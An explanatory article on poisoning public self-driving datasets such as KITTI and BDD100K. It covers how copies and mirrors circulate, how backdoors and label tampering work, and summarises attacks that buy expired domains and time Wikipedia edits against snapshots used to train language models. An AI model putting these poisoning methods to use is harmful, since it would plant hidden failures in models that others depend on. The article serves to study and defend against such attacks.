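# Poisoning Public Driving Datasets: KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open and BDD100K

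## The four driving datasets and what poisoning means

KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and BDD100K are free collections of road recordings in which people have marked the cars, pedestrians, cyclists and other objects. Researchers use them to train perception models, the part of a self-driving system that uses camera images and laser scans to identify and locate nearby objects. They also use the datasets to compare models on the same test. Few university groups could gather such data themselves, since it takes an instrumented car, a crew and a great deal of paid labelling. As a result, many models are trained on the same few datasets, which researchers download over the internet.

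Data poisoning means changing training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. To poison a driving dataset, an attacker only needs to change the data before training, without access to anyone's model or car.

### The datasets

KITTI is the oldest of the four. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago put it online in March 2012. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) describes the car, a Volkswagen station wagon with four cameras, a GPS unit and a rotating laser scanner (a lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser pulses off objects). The researchers drove it in and around Karlsruhe on five days in the autumn of 2011, always in daylight. They recorded six hours and released about a quarter of that as raw data. *The KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite* (Geiger, 2012) reports that they used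 22 annotators for the 3D boxes around objects. They got the labels for partly hidden objects through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. KITTI's makers publish everything under a Creative Commons licence (BY-NC-SA 3.0), which lets anyone copy and alter the data for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and share altered versions under the same terms.

nuTonomy, a robotaxi start-up that later became Motional, released a sample of nuScenes in September 2018 and the full set in March 2019. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand from drives in Boston and Singapore, favouring difficult ones with jaywalkers, construction sites or rain. Each car carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Scale AI, a labelling contractor, drew the boxes. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, admit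 that Scale's own quality control was "undocumented", but say their team also checked every object track in a 3D viewer, then rendered videos of each scene with the boxes drawn in, and found several missing annotations that way. The licence is also Creative Commons non-commercial, free for academics and start-ups, and larger firms can buy commercial terms.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, first released its dataset in August 2019. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, describe 1,150 scenes from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, recorded with five lidars and five cameras, with every label drawn and reviewed by trained people. What goes by the name today is larger and more mixed. Waymo lists three datasets:

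- Perception, the descendant of the 2019 release, with 2,030 segments.
- Motion, with 103,354 segments.
- End-to-End Driving, with 5,000 segments, although the parts that Waymo itemises on its download page come to 4,021.

A model trained on the Perception data produced the boxes in Motion, so a fault in the Perception labels could in principle pass into Motion.

Waymo's terms are the strictest of the four. Its licence (Waymo, 2025) allows only non-commercial use of the data. Users may not use any model trained on the data to operate a vehicle or help operate one, and they may share copies only with people who have registered with Waymo and accepted the same terms.

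The University of California, Berkeley, released BDD100K in mid-2018. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, which tens of thousands of drivers uploaded with the support of Nexar, a dashcam company. The dataset is the most varied of the four in weather, time of day and place, but it contains no laser scans. For the image tasks, annotators labelled only the frame at the tenth second of each video, so the commonly used part is small. Voxel51's *BDD100K* page lists 7.10 GB for the images and their labels, while the full collection has more than 1,000 hours of footage. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for bdd100k-validation*, which accompanies a third party's copy of part of the set, reproduces a licence that allows free use, copying and modification for education, research and non-profit purposes and reserves commercial use for members of two Berkeley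 consortia.

The dataset sizes below come from the comparison tables in the papers by Sun and colleagues and Caesar and colleagues.

| Dataset | Hours of driving | Frames with object labels | 3D boxes | Object classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1.5 | 15,000 | 80,000 or 200,000 | 8 |
| nuScenes | 5.5 | 40,000 | 1.4 million | 23 |
| Waymo (2019 paper) | 6.4 | 230,000 | 12 million | 4 |
| BDD100K | about 1,000 | 100,000 | none, 2D boxes only | 10 |

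Published counts of KITTI's 3D boxes disagree. Sun and colleagues give 80,000 and Caesar and colleagues give 200,000, presumably because they counted different parts of the dataset. A user who wanted to check a downloaded copy by counting its boxes would not know which number to expect.

The licences mostly limit lawful use of a poisoned model to research, though companies can pay for or negotiate the right to use one in products. KITTI, nuScenes and BDD100K also let anyone distribute altered copies of the data for non-commercial use without asking the publisher.

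### One labelled frame

KITTI's object-detection benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, each with a matching laser scan, according to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* page. Only the training labels are public.

A KITTI training frame has three main files. The colour photograph is a lossless PNG. The laser scan is a binary file of about 1.9 MB that holds some 120,000 points, each with three coordinates and a number for how strongly the surface reflected the laser. The labels are in a plain text file with one line per object. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, includes a KITTI loader that matches each image to its label file by file name alone.

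A line in the text file looks like this (the example is invented):

`Pedestrian 0.00 0 1.37 737.00 168.10 771.00 252.30 1.75 0.60 0.80 3.00 1.65 15.00 1.57`

The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, explains the fields. The two values after the class show how far the object runs off the edge of the picture and how much of it is hidden, here none in both cases. The 1.37 is the angle, in radians, from which the camera sees the object. The next four numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges of a rectangle in the picture, in pixels. The three after that are the object's height, width and length in metres, followed by its position relative to the camera: 3 metres to the right, 1.65 metres down and 15 metres ahead. The cameras sat 1.65 metres above the road, so this person is standing on it. The last number is the direction the object faces, as a rotation about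 the vertical axis. Other firms' tools have also adopted this layout. For example, NVIDIA asks users to supply their own data in it in its *Data Input for Object Detection* guide.

If someone deletes a pedestrian's line from the label file, the photograph still shows the person and the scan still has points where the person's body reflected the laser. But during training, the software scores the model's guesses against the label file. It therefore marks down a model that correctly reports a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, counting the report as a false alarm, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that report a little less likely next time. In July 2012, KITTI added "don't care" regions to cover unlabelled objects, and training code can skip these regions. Deleting a line doesn't create such a region, so the training code treats that patch of road as empty.

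The deletion takes out fewer than ninety characters. The download of images and labels that TensorFlow uses is 11.71 GiB.

### Poisoning, defined

Write the clean dataset as *D* = {(*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)}, where each *x* is a sample (an image, a scan, or the two together) and each *y* is its labels. The attacker puts *D*′ in its place. A budget limits how far the two may differ: at most *εn* samples, where *ε* is the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. The victim runs a training procedure *A* as usual and ends up with the model *A*(*D*′) where the clean data would have given *A*(*D*). The attacker's problem is then

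maximise *G*(*A*(*D*′)) over every *D*′ with *d*(*D*, *D*′) ≤ *εn*,

where *G* measures how well the resulting model does what the attacker wants and *d* counts the altered samples. What makes this hard is the *A* in the middle. Strictly, the attacker can judge a candidate *D*′ only by training a model on it, and someone who tampers with a public dataset doesn't know which *A* to use, because every downloader picks their own model and settings. A poisoned copy has to work on strangers' training runs.

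A poisoning rate of 1% is 74 of KITTI's 7,481 training images, or 700 of BDD100K's 70,000. But the rate depends on what counts as a sample, which is ambiguous in driving data. An average labelled frame in nuScenes holds about 35 boxes, by Caesar and colleagues' figures, so an attacker who altered one box in every frame would have a poisoning rate of 100% counted by frames and about 3% counted by boxes. Frames are also not independent of each other. The nuScenes annotators labelled two frames a second, so a pedestrian who stays in view for a whole scene has about 40 boxes, and deleting one leaves about 39 correct boxes for the same person. In the Waymo data, 12 million boxes belong to only about 113,000 tracked objects.

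Attacks differ in what *G* rewards. Some aim to make the model worse at everything by scrambling enough of the labels. This is the crudest aim and probably the easiest to detect, because the model's scores drop on any clean test set. A targeted attack makes the model fail only on chosen inputs. For example, the model might fail to report one make of delivery van but otherwise perform normally. Its overall score would barely change, but testing it on that van would reveal the failure.

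A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be an object or pattern in the scene, such as a certain sticker on the back of a car. Without it, the model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the backdoor. Researchers have built backdoors into driving models in experiments. To use one, an attacker must both poison the training data and get the trigger in front of the victim's sensors.

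Poisoning differs from evasion, the better-known attack that fools a finished model. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attacks on vehicle vision by whether they enter through the data, the model or the input, and list poisoning and evasion as separate entries among eight. One evasion attack in their survey uses a road patch that looks like dirt to steer a lane-keeping system to the left, without any tampering with the model's training. With a backdoor, the attacker could use any pattern for the patch, because that pattern would have been in the training data.

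Poisoning attacks differ in method as well as aim. Wrong-label poisoning leaves labels that do not match the scene. The deleted pedestrian is one example, and others are a box shifted by a metre and a cyclist relabelled as "Misc", KITTI's catch-all class. A KITTI label has fifteen values, and it can be wrong in only one of them.

Clean-label poisoning alters the images or scans but leaves their labels correct. Suppose an attacker adds the same faint pattern to many photographs of vans, all correctly labelled. Because the pattern reliably accompanies vans in that training set, the model may learn to rely on it and report a van wherever the pattern appears. This attack is generally harder to carry out because the model can already recognise vans by their shape and has little need of the pattern. However, a reviewer who compared every box with its picture would find all the labels correct.

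Even wrong labels are poor evidence of an attack, because datasets that nobody has tampered with also contain many of them. A pedestrian missing from the labels is usually an annotator's mistake. KITTI's makers replaced a broken test image in July 2012, refined their depth and motion data in 2013 and fixed bugs in the road labels in 2015. Waymo was still correcting motorcyclist labels in March 2024.

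### Telling one copy from another

Standard tools can check whether a file is the one the publisher released, but not whether its labels are true. A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that anyone can run on a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters whether the input is the single line above or the whole archive. If any bit of the file changes, so does the digest. Deleting the pedestrian's line, for example, changes the digest of the label file and of any archive that contains it. A checksum is a digest published so that downloaders can run the same function on their copy and check that the results match. A digital signature is proof that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file or a list of digests. The publisher computes it with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public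 key.

Many people handle a dataset between its publication and a training run. Somebody administers the publisher's server, others host copies or convert the files to a new format, and a colleague may have put the data on the lab's shared disk years ago. On 7 September 2026, KITTI's maintainers had to restore their servers to their state on 7 August, and they asked everyone who had submitted results in between to resubmit them. They gave no cause, and it could have been as ordinary as a failed disk. They mentioned only the results and did not say whether the dataset files people downloaded in those weeks were affected. Who can change the files between publication and training, and who would notice?

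## Where people get their copies

All four publishers have asked people to register before downloading. People can also download KITTI and nuScenes files from Amazon storage without an account, and third parties offer copies of all four datasets. Who could have altered a lab's files depends on where the lab downloaded them.

### The official routes

KITTI's maintainers, citing "current regulations", require everyone who downloads the dataset to register and say what they want it for. According to KITTI's *Registration* page, new users enter an institutional email address and receive a confirmation link within a few minutes. The maintainers manually review only requests from people who want to submit results to the leaderboard. The full recordings require the same login, according to KITTI's *Raw data* page.

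However, KITTI's archives also sit in a public bucket, a file container in Amazon's cloud storage, and anyone with the link can download them. Qureshi (2026), in *Getting the KITTI data*, tells computer vision students at Ontario Tech University that they need neither an account nor a request form. The students run a short script or click two links that also appear on KITTI's own benchmark page. PyTorch's KITTI loader uses the same bucket, according to a copy of its code on DagsHub, a platform for machine-learning projects. DagsHub's users can also stream the bucket's files into their own programs without saving a copy first (*KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite Dataset for Machine Learning*).

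Many people who train on KITTI have probably never seen its login page. Registration does little to stop an attacker, who can copy and republish the data either way. It helps security by giving the publisher a list of addresses to write to if the files turn out to be bad, but people who downloaded directly from the storage bucket are not on that list.

The bucket is listed in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, Amazon's catalogue of free datasets. Its entry, *KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite*, names the Max Planck campus in Tübingen as the manager and gives the update frequency as "Not updated". Amazon does not vouch for the data in the registry. According to the registry, third parties provide and maintain the data unless a dataset's documentation states otherwise. KITTI's maintainers did not mention the bucket when they announced the server restoration of September 2026.

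nuScenes has the same split. On the website, people create an account, accept the terms of use and log in, and then see a list of archives. They need all of them for the software that reads the data, according to Motional's *nuScenes devkit* page. But Motional also has an entry for nuScenes in Amazon's registry. That entry points to a bucket in Amazon's Tokyo region and to a second address on CloudFront, Amazon's network for delivering files from servers near the user. It includes a command that lists the bucket's contents with the option `--no-sign-request`, which tells Amazon's tool to send no credentials. For nuPlan, Motional's later and larger dataset, the Registry of Open Data on AWS's *nuPlan* entry has the plain words "No AWS account required".

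Waymo has no such workaround. It keeps its files in Google Cloud buckets, and visitors who use its access button sign in with a Google account and must then accept the licence. Users can also download the files from the command line. ScenarioNet, an open-source toolkit that converts several driving datasets into one format, has users log in with Google's own tool and copy the files from the bucket. Waymo's *FAQ* warns users not to consider the licence open source.

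With Waymo, a version number alone may not identify which official copy someone has. Waymo lists twelve numbered versions of the Perception dataset, from 1.0 in August 2019 to 1.4.3 and 2.0.1 in March 2024, and still links to files for each. Perception and Motion are numbered separately, so "version 1.2" could mean Perception data from March 2020 or Motion data from March 2023. The End-to-End dataset came out as version 1.0.0 in March 2025. In April Waymo added 200 training runs, a new test set and a validation set but still lists the dataset as 1.0.0, so two people who downloaded it that spring could have different files even if neither copy is faulty.

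Third-party instructions also keep users on old versions. ScenarioNet's download command fetches Motion 1.2.0, although Waymo is now at 1.3.1. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue offers a preprocessed copy of Perception 1.0, from Google's storage, because it loads faster. The catalogue lists 14,884 training examples for that version and 158,081 for version 1.2.

BDD100K has moved more than the other three. When Yu and colleagues announced it in 2018, they sent people to an address at Berkeley. The university deposited the data in a Berkeley research repository on 1 January 2021, according to the licence text accompanying a third party's copy on Hugging Face. The description of that copy lists a group at ETH Zurich as the dataset's current manager. According to a notice on GitHub, the project's code has moved "permanently" to a new account. Vis4D, a computer vision library, lists a separate website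 as the dataset's home page and the source for its licence.

Not every guide reflects these moves. The 2026 documentation of Voxel51, which makes a tool for browsing datasets, still tells users to register at the 2018 Berkeley address for BDD100K download links. GitHub's *Prepare Datasets*, a guide for people training models on BDD100K, sends them to "the official website" and lists the packages each task needs. A newcomer who reads both Voxel51's instructions and Vis4D's code finds two addresses for the dataset, either of which could seem official.

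### Copies from third parties

Downloads are easiest to count for mirrors on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload models and datasets. The site shows each dataset's downloads for the previous month, and the figures are large for two unofficial copies of BDD100K. In June 2026, the figure was 12,084 for *BDD100K-Images*, which someone uploaded for their own project. In September 2026, it was 6,171 for *BDD100K videos*, whose uploader split the original archive into 19 parts of up to 100 GiB each without recompressing it.

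The other download counts are lower. A repackaged copy of Waymo's Motion data, about 135 GB in 1,300 pieces, had 1,359 downloads in a month on Hugging Face in June 2026. Its uploader refers readers to Waymo's licence, which restricts sharing. A partial nuScenes copy on Hugging Face, with 4,074 rows of camera images and no description, had 62 downloads in May. *KITTI Raw Dataset (Mirror)* had 18 downloads in April, and its uploader had left a placeholder instead of KITTI's terms.

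The gap in mirror downloads may reflect how easy the official copies are to get, since BDD100K's official home has moved and its mirrors get many downloads, while KITTI and nuScenes have open buckets and their mirrors get few. But a handful of repositories in different months is thin evidence, and the paper-tracking site Awesome Papers lists a counterexample on its undated *KITTI* page, a KITTI copy with 1,294 Hugging Face downloads. Download counts also don't measure the number of users. A cluster job that fetches the data every night can add thirty to the monthly total, while a professor who downloads it once and shares the files with forty students may add one.

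Some of these repositories include little information about where their files came from. The uploader of Hugging Face's *kitti*, a conversion to the Parquet table format, recorded the licence as "unknown", though KITTI's home page lists one. The BDD100K copy whose description places the dataset at ETH Zurich uses text from another Hugging Face repository, a 10,000-image validation subset, so the description is of that subset's files.

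Mirrors also exist outside Hugging Face. Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data directly between users' computers, lists a 4.34 GB file containing one KITTI drive. The listing credits Geiger and colleagues for the recording but does not show who made the torrent. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of computer vision datasets, offers Yu and colleagues' 100,000 images as a single 5 GB download. Users also upload copies of driving datasets to Kaggle, Google's data-science site. Chinese dataset platforms host their own copies, and at least one nuScenes repository on Hugging Face appears to be a re-upload from one of them. Some proxies serve Hugging Face's pages from a different address, and anyone who downloads through one depends on its operator as well as on the person who uploaded the dataset.

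University computing centres also hold mirrors, though users may not recognise them as such. C3SE's *Datasets for training machine learning algorithms* describes the arrangement at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where a researcher loads a named module and the system points their program to a copy of the dataset on shared storage. C3SE asks people not to use the folder's path directly because it may change. Only members of a licence group can open the nuScenes copy. C3SE has marked its KITTI, BDD100K and Waymo copies for removal, and anyone who still wants them has to contact support or find the data elsewhere. The Waymo copy is labelled "1.2.0", which could be either of the two Waymo releases with that number.

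A mirror can also differ from the official copy without anyone tampering with it. KITTI's maintainers promise to remove data from their server if a person who appears in it objects, and nuScenes has a take-down form for such requests, though Fong and colleagues write that these cases are very rare. A mirror keeps the version the publisher was serving when someone copied it, so a difference between the two may mean only that the publisher later removed data at someone's request.

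### Why people use mirrors

Size is an obvious reason to share copies. The BDD100K video archive is more than 1,800 GiB, which takes nearly two days to download over a steady 100-megabit-per-second connection. Splitting it into 19 parts means that a failure at hour forty requires downloading only one part again. C3SE describes nuScenes' labelled scenes as coming in ten large archives, and a department with thirty students has good reason to download them once and share them.

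People also turn to other copies when connections are slow or broken. Qureshi put both KITTI road archives on the course website for students who find the KITTI server "slow or unreachable", and assures them that the data is the same. Students have good reason to believe him, but they are relying on a lecturer's word, and most mirrors offer less assurance than that.

Registration deters some people and prevents others from getting the official copies. KITTI's form calls for an institutional address, which a hobbyist may not have. Downloading from Waymo requires a Google account, and mainland China blocks Google's services, so a domestic copy is much more convenient there.

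Official links also stop working. Fong and colleagues cite Astyx HiRes2019, the first driving dataset with a radar that measures height as well as distance and direction, which became unavailable after another company bought the publisher. None of the four datasets here has disappeared this way. But old links to them stay in tutorials and code for years, and someone who finds one broken will probably search for the dataset's name and download whatever comes up.

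Ready-made formats may matter more than all the other sources because the user doesn't have to choose a mirror. Ultralytics, the company behind the popular YOLO object detectors, offers its own conversion of KITTI's labelled images. Ultralytics' *KITTI Dataset* lists the download as 390.5 MB, and the software fetches it automatically from the company's GitHub account the first time someone trains on it. The original download is about 30 times larger, although it includes the test images, which Ultralytics leaves out. The short command that starts the training doesn't show that the files come from Ultralytics and not from KITTI.

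Conversions also save time and computing power. C3SE warns that reading many small files is slow and recommends packing data into a few large ones. LanceDB's *kitti 2d detection* page describes a KITTI conversion that users can load through Hugging Face's standard tools or search like a database. OpenDriveLab's *Data Prep* guide for UniAD, a driving model, gives nuScenes users two options. The first is to download index files the group has already prepared, and the second is to run a script to make their own.

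### How much research depends on mirrors

Nobody seems to have counted the papers or projects that train on a mirror. Awesome Papers counts 43 papers that use KITTI, regardless of where they got it. Individual cases are easy to find, but they are little evidence of how common the practice is. For example, the uploader of the repackaged Waymo Motion data used it to train a published implementation of a motion-prediction model, and links to the code.

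Citations don't show which copy of a dataset a paper used, because they credit the people who made the dataset wherever the copy came from. Qureshi asks students to cite the 2012 KITTI paper whether they used the Amazon bucket or the course website. C3SE gives the nuScenes paper as the citation for its own shared copy. Ultralytics asks for the 2013 KITTI paper. Someone who later learned that one KITTI mirror was bad could find thousands of papers that cite KITTI, but couldn't tell from the citations which ones had used that mirror.

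Amazon's registry suggests a better citation for both KITTI and nuScenes, giving the dataset's name, the date of access and the address of the registry entry. If researchers recorded these details for every download, anyone who discovered a bad mirror could at least list the suspect results.

The table gives the routes for each dataset. For BDD100K, the access rule is the one in Voxel51's instructions.

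| Dataset | Official host | Access rule | Main kinds of mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI's website and an Amazon bucket | Account for the website, none for the bucket | Hugging Face conversions, Ultralytics' automatic download, torrents, university copies |
| nuScenes | Motional's website and an Amazon bucket | Account and terms for the website, none for the bucket | Partial copies on Hugging Face, university clusters, Chinese platforms |
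| Waymo | Google Cloud buckets | Google account and licence | Repackaged Motion data on Hugging Face, university clusters |
| BDD100K | Berkeley at first, later a separate website | Registration to get links | Images and videos on Hugging Face, Dataset Ninja, university clusters |

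## What has been shown about poisoning datasets hosted on the web

Every copy of KITTI or nuScenes, official or not, contains the pictures themselves, but many of the largest image datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption or label for each. Users download the pictures from the websites that host them. LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images that the non-profit LAION released in 2021, is one example. Publishing only the addresses avoids the expense of storing that many pictures and the privacy and copyright problems of distributing other people's photographs.

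Hundreds of papers on poisoning assume an attacker who can already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could gain that access. Split-view poisoning means changing web content after a dataset's makers have indexed it, so that people who download it later get different content. Frontrunning poisoning means editing crowd-sourced content just before a scheduled snapshot. The paper, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, remains the main evidence on how outsiders could poison datasets through the web.

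### Buying expired addresses

Some image datasets are distributed as a list of web addresses and captions. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can register it and decide what every address under it returns. The list still points to the same addresses, so the new owner can replace the original pictures with any others. The new owner doesn't have to know when people will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase gets the new pictures. They can't change the captions, which are stored in the list itself.

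Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets to see how many were for sale. They did this in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar was offering the name, and left out names that resellers had already taken.

Three of the ten datasets were collections of faces from 2010 to 2015, mostly celebrities. The other seven were lists of captioned images from 2018 to 2022. Older datasets generally had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.48% in PubFig, the oldest, and 0.71% in LAION-400M. But even a new dataset could be vulnerable. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, Carlini and colleagues found that $1,000 would buy control of 0.1% of its images. Collecting the list had taken almost a year, long enough for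 some of the first websites to disappear.

LAION-400M lists 408 million images. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought domains holding 0.01% of them, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year, or about 0.15 cents an image. The price per image rises for larger purchases because an attacker would buy cheap domains with many images first. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of the images, about 200,000, at up to half a cent each.

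Buying an expired domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download images from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, about 15 million a month. Most of these requests were unrelated to training data, so they counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, including some from all six domains, and if at least half its requests were for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, this rule cut 2,401 IP addresses to 64. Over six months they still counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the rule would have missed anyone who spread a download over several machines.

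The researchers who bought the expired domains didn't poison any of the datasets. Their servers answered every image request with a "not found" error, so downloaders were no worse off than when the domains had lapsed. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the name to its former owner, but no one accepted.

To measure the effect on a model, the researchers altered a local copy of LAION-400M and used it to train CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions containing the word whose pictures sat on domains that could be bought, and replaced all 1,000 pictures with one unrelated photograph. The domains for all ten labels cost no more than $1,000 in total. The trained model put six of the ten photographs under the planted label, an attack success rate of 60%.

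A second set of ten attacks used captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. Each attack aimed to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a harmless picture, and nine succeeded.

Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset. To save money, Carlini and colleagues put all twenty attacks into a single training run, so the model saw up to 20,000 altered images, or 0.005%. Twenty targets in one model is a small sample. CLIP also learns from loose captions, while a driving detector learns from boxes that people drew around objects, so the success rates are weak evidence about detectors. The attacker leaves the captions alone, but this is not clean-label poisoning, because a caption about apples becomes a wrong label when its picture is replaced with one of something else.

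The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, including three released after they first published the attack. Both are right, so defenders face a common vulnerability that has a long-established fix. Six of the ten datasets have since added a digest for each image.

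### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but people who train language models usually download snapshots of the site. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, makes snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a bad edit is on a page when the snapshot program reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a minute later. Wikipedia can make up a large share of a model's training text, and it supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018.

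The attacker has to guess when the program will copy a particular article. Several programs run side by side, and each works through its share of articles in order of their ID numbers. A full run takes nearly a day, but the pace hardly changes from one snapshot to the next, and Wikimedia publishes the start time. The prediction for article *i* is therefore

*t̂ᵢ* = *t*₀ + (*t′ᵢ* − *t′*₀),

where *t*₀ is the start of the current snapshot, *t′*₀ is the start of the previous one, and *t′ᵢ* is when the previous one copied the article. An article copied nine hours into the last run will come up about nine hours into this one.

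Wikimedia doesn't publish *t′ᵢ*, but it can be estimated from the article's edit history. The program copied the article after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't. Those two edits may be days apart, so Carlini and colleagues used edits to neighbouring articles to narrow the range. Their estimates of past copying times were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot fell within about 30 minutes of the copying times they later estimated for it.

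They then measured how long bad edits last, using the comments that editors leave when they undo something. About 32% of the reversals between January 2021 and June 2022 came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker who can time an edit to within an hour will therefore often succeed, but can fail by editing too late, after the program has passed, or too early, so that a volunteer has time to notice. If *a* is the adjustment the attacker makes to the predicted time, the expected share of successful edits is the average over all articles of

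(1 − *pᵢ*(*a*)) × *Tᵢ*(*a*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that someone undoes the edit before the snapshot, and *Tᵢ* is 1 if the edit arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. The best choice of *a* gave 6.5% for English Wikipedia. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier targets, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

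Limits on how fast an account can edit, and bans on suspicious internet addresses, would stop an attacker long before they had poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia in a day. The figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit gets through. Carlini and colleagues calculated it entirely from public records because they thought it would be wrong to vandalise articles as a test. They assumed the least favourable timing for the attacker, but they chose *a* with hindsight, and a real attacker could only approximate it from earlier snapshots.

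They proposed two defences, both based on timing. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for the whole run to be sure of it being copied. Bad edits are reversed after 2.5 hours on average, so a 24-hour run would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. Or Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in that time. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the share that survives from 50% to 10%.

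Attackers could get around both by choosing neglected articles or small-language editions, or by making changes that look fine to a human reader. Random ordering also fails if an attacker with many accounts keeps restoring the edit. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before publication, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the schedule.

### What carries over to the four driving datasets

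Almost none of these attacks work on KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open or BDD100K, because their publishers distribute the images and labels together in a limited number of large archives. The images are not spread across thousands of small websites, so buying expired domains would not give an attacker control of any KITTI images.

An attacker needs control of the host that serves the archives, which gives much more access than a dataset distributed as a list of links. With LAION-400M, $1,000 spent on domain names gives control of 0.05% of the images and none of the captions. Someone who could replace the files on KITTI's official host could change any image, scan or label in the dataset. Gaining that control is much harder than registering a domain name, and it has no listed price.

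The poisoning rates don't carry over to driving datasets either. 0.01% of KITTI's 7,481 training images is less than one image. The 1,000 pictures that Carlini and colleagues used for each attack would be 13% of KITTI and 1.4% of BDD100K's 70,000 training images, so a user would be far more likely to come across them than in a web-scale dataset.

An expired domain could still be a risk if it were the dataset's own. Some guides still give BDD100K's former address, and if any publisher let such an address lapse, the buyer could offer a complete altered archive to everyone who followed an old tutorial. A university's main domain is unlikely to lapse, but a project's own domain could if nobody remembers to renew it after the students who built the site have left. Publishers can prevent this cheaply by keeping old domains registered and redirecting them.

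Frontrunning needs data that the public can edit and a snapshot taken at a predictable time, and none of the four datasets appears to have either. Paid or in-house annotators drew most of the labels, and the publishers issue corrections themselves. People can submit results to KITTI's leaderboard, but those don't become training data. BDD100K comes closest, because its footage came from tens of thousands of ordinary drivers. A driver could have staged a scene for the dashcam before Berkeley released the dataset, but it would have been one clip among 100,000, and the annotators would have labelled what they saw.

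### Driving datasets made of YouTube links

Some newer driving datasets are lists of links. In *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that predicts the next frames of a driving video almost anywhere in the world, so they needed far more footage than any instrumented car had recorded. They took 2,139 videos, totaling 1,747 hours, from 43 YouTube uploaders who regularly post long drives. They then added seven existing datasets, including nuScenes, to make the 2,059-hour OpenDV-2K.

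OpenDriveLab, the research group behind the *OpenDV-YouTube* dataset, released the list of videos in March 2024 with scripts for downloading them. The dataset's Hugging Face page has only the text labels, so users must fetch the videos separately. Yang and colleagues mention two smaller collections of the same kind, ACO with 120 hours of video and SelfD with 100.

*CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) is much bigger. It covers 36,204 hours of ordinary city driving in 238 countries and territories, with stretches selected from 82,484 YouTube uploads. The dataset includes the video identifiers, the start and end of each stretch, and boxes that an object detector drew around cars, people and other objects, but no footage.

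A YouTube link is much safer to depend on than an ordinary web address. All the videos are under one domain, which isn't going to lapse. An uploader can't swap one video for another, because any new upload gets a new address, according to YouTube's *Replace or delete your video*. Uploaders can still delete a video or cut pieces out of it, and YouTube's *Trim your videos* says a trimmed video keeps its address, view count and comments. If a video has more than 100,000 views, YouTube may refuse any edit except blurring faces, unless the channel belongs to its Partner Programme, through which uploaders earn money.

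Split-view poisoning is therefore possible here only in a weak form. Someone who took over an uploader's account could remove scenes, perhaps every scene with a cyclist, but couldn't add a scene with a trigger in it. The attack that worked on CLIP isn't possible here because it depended on replacing pictures.

Cuts can also misalign the footage with its labels. Alam and colleagues record where each stretch begins in seconds from the start of the upload, and their boxes follow the frames from there. If an uploader trimmed a ten-second title sequence from the beginning, every later box would land on footage from ten seconds further into the drive, where the pedestrian it marks may be out of sight. It would be hard to steer a model towards a chosen mistake this way, but the cut would add wrong labels, and an uploader could make it innocently while tidying up an old video.

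Alam and colleagues advise users to compare the duration and frame rate of what they download with the published values. A cut before the chosen stretch would shift its frames but could pass that check, because the stretch would keep its length unless the video now ended too early. The paper also suggests rerunning the detector and comparing the boxes when exact alignment matters, which would reveal the shift.

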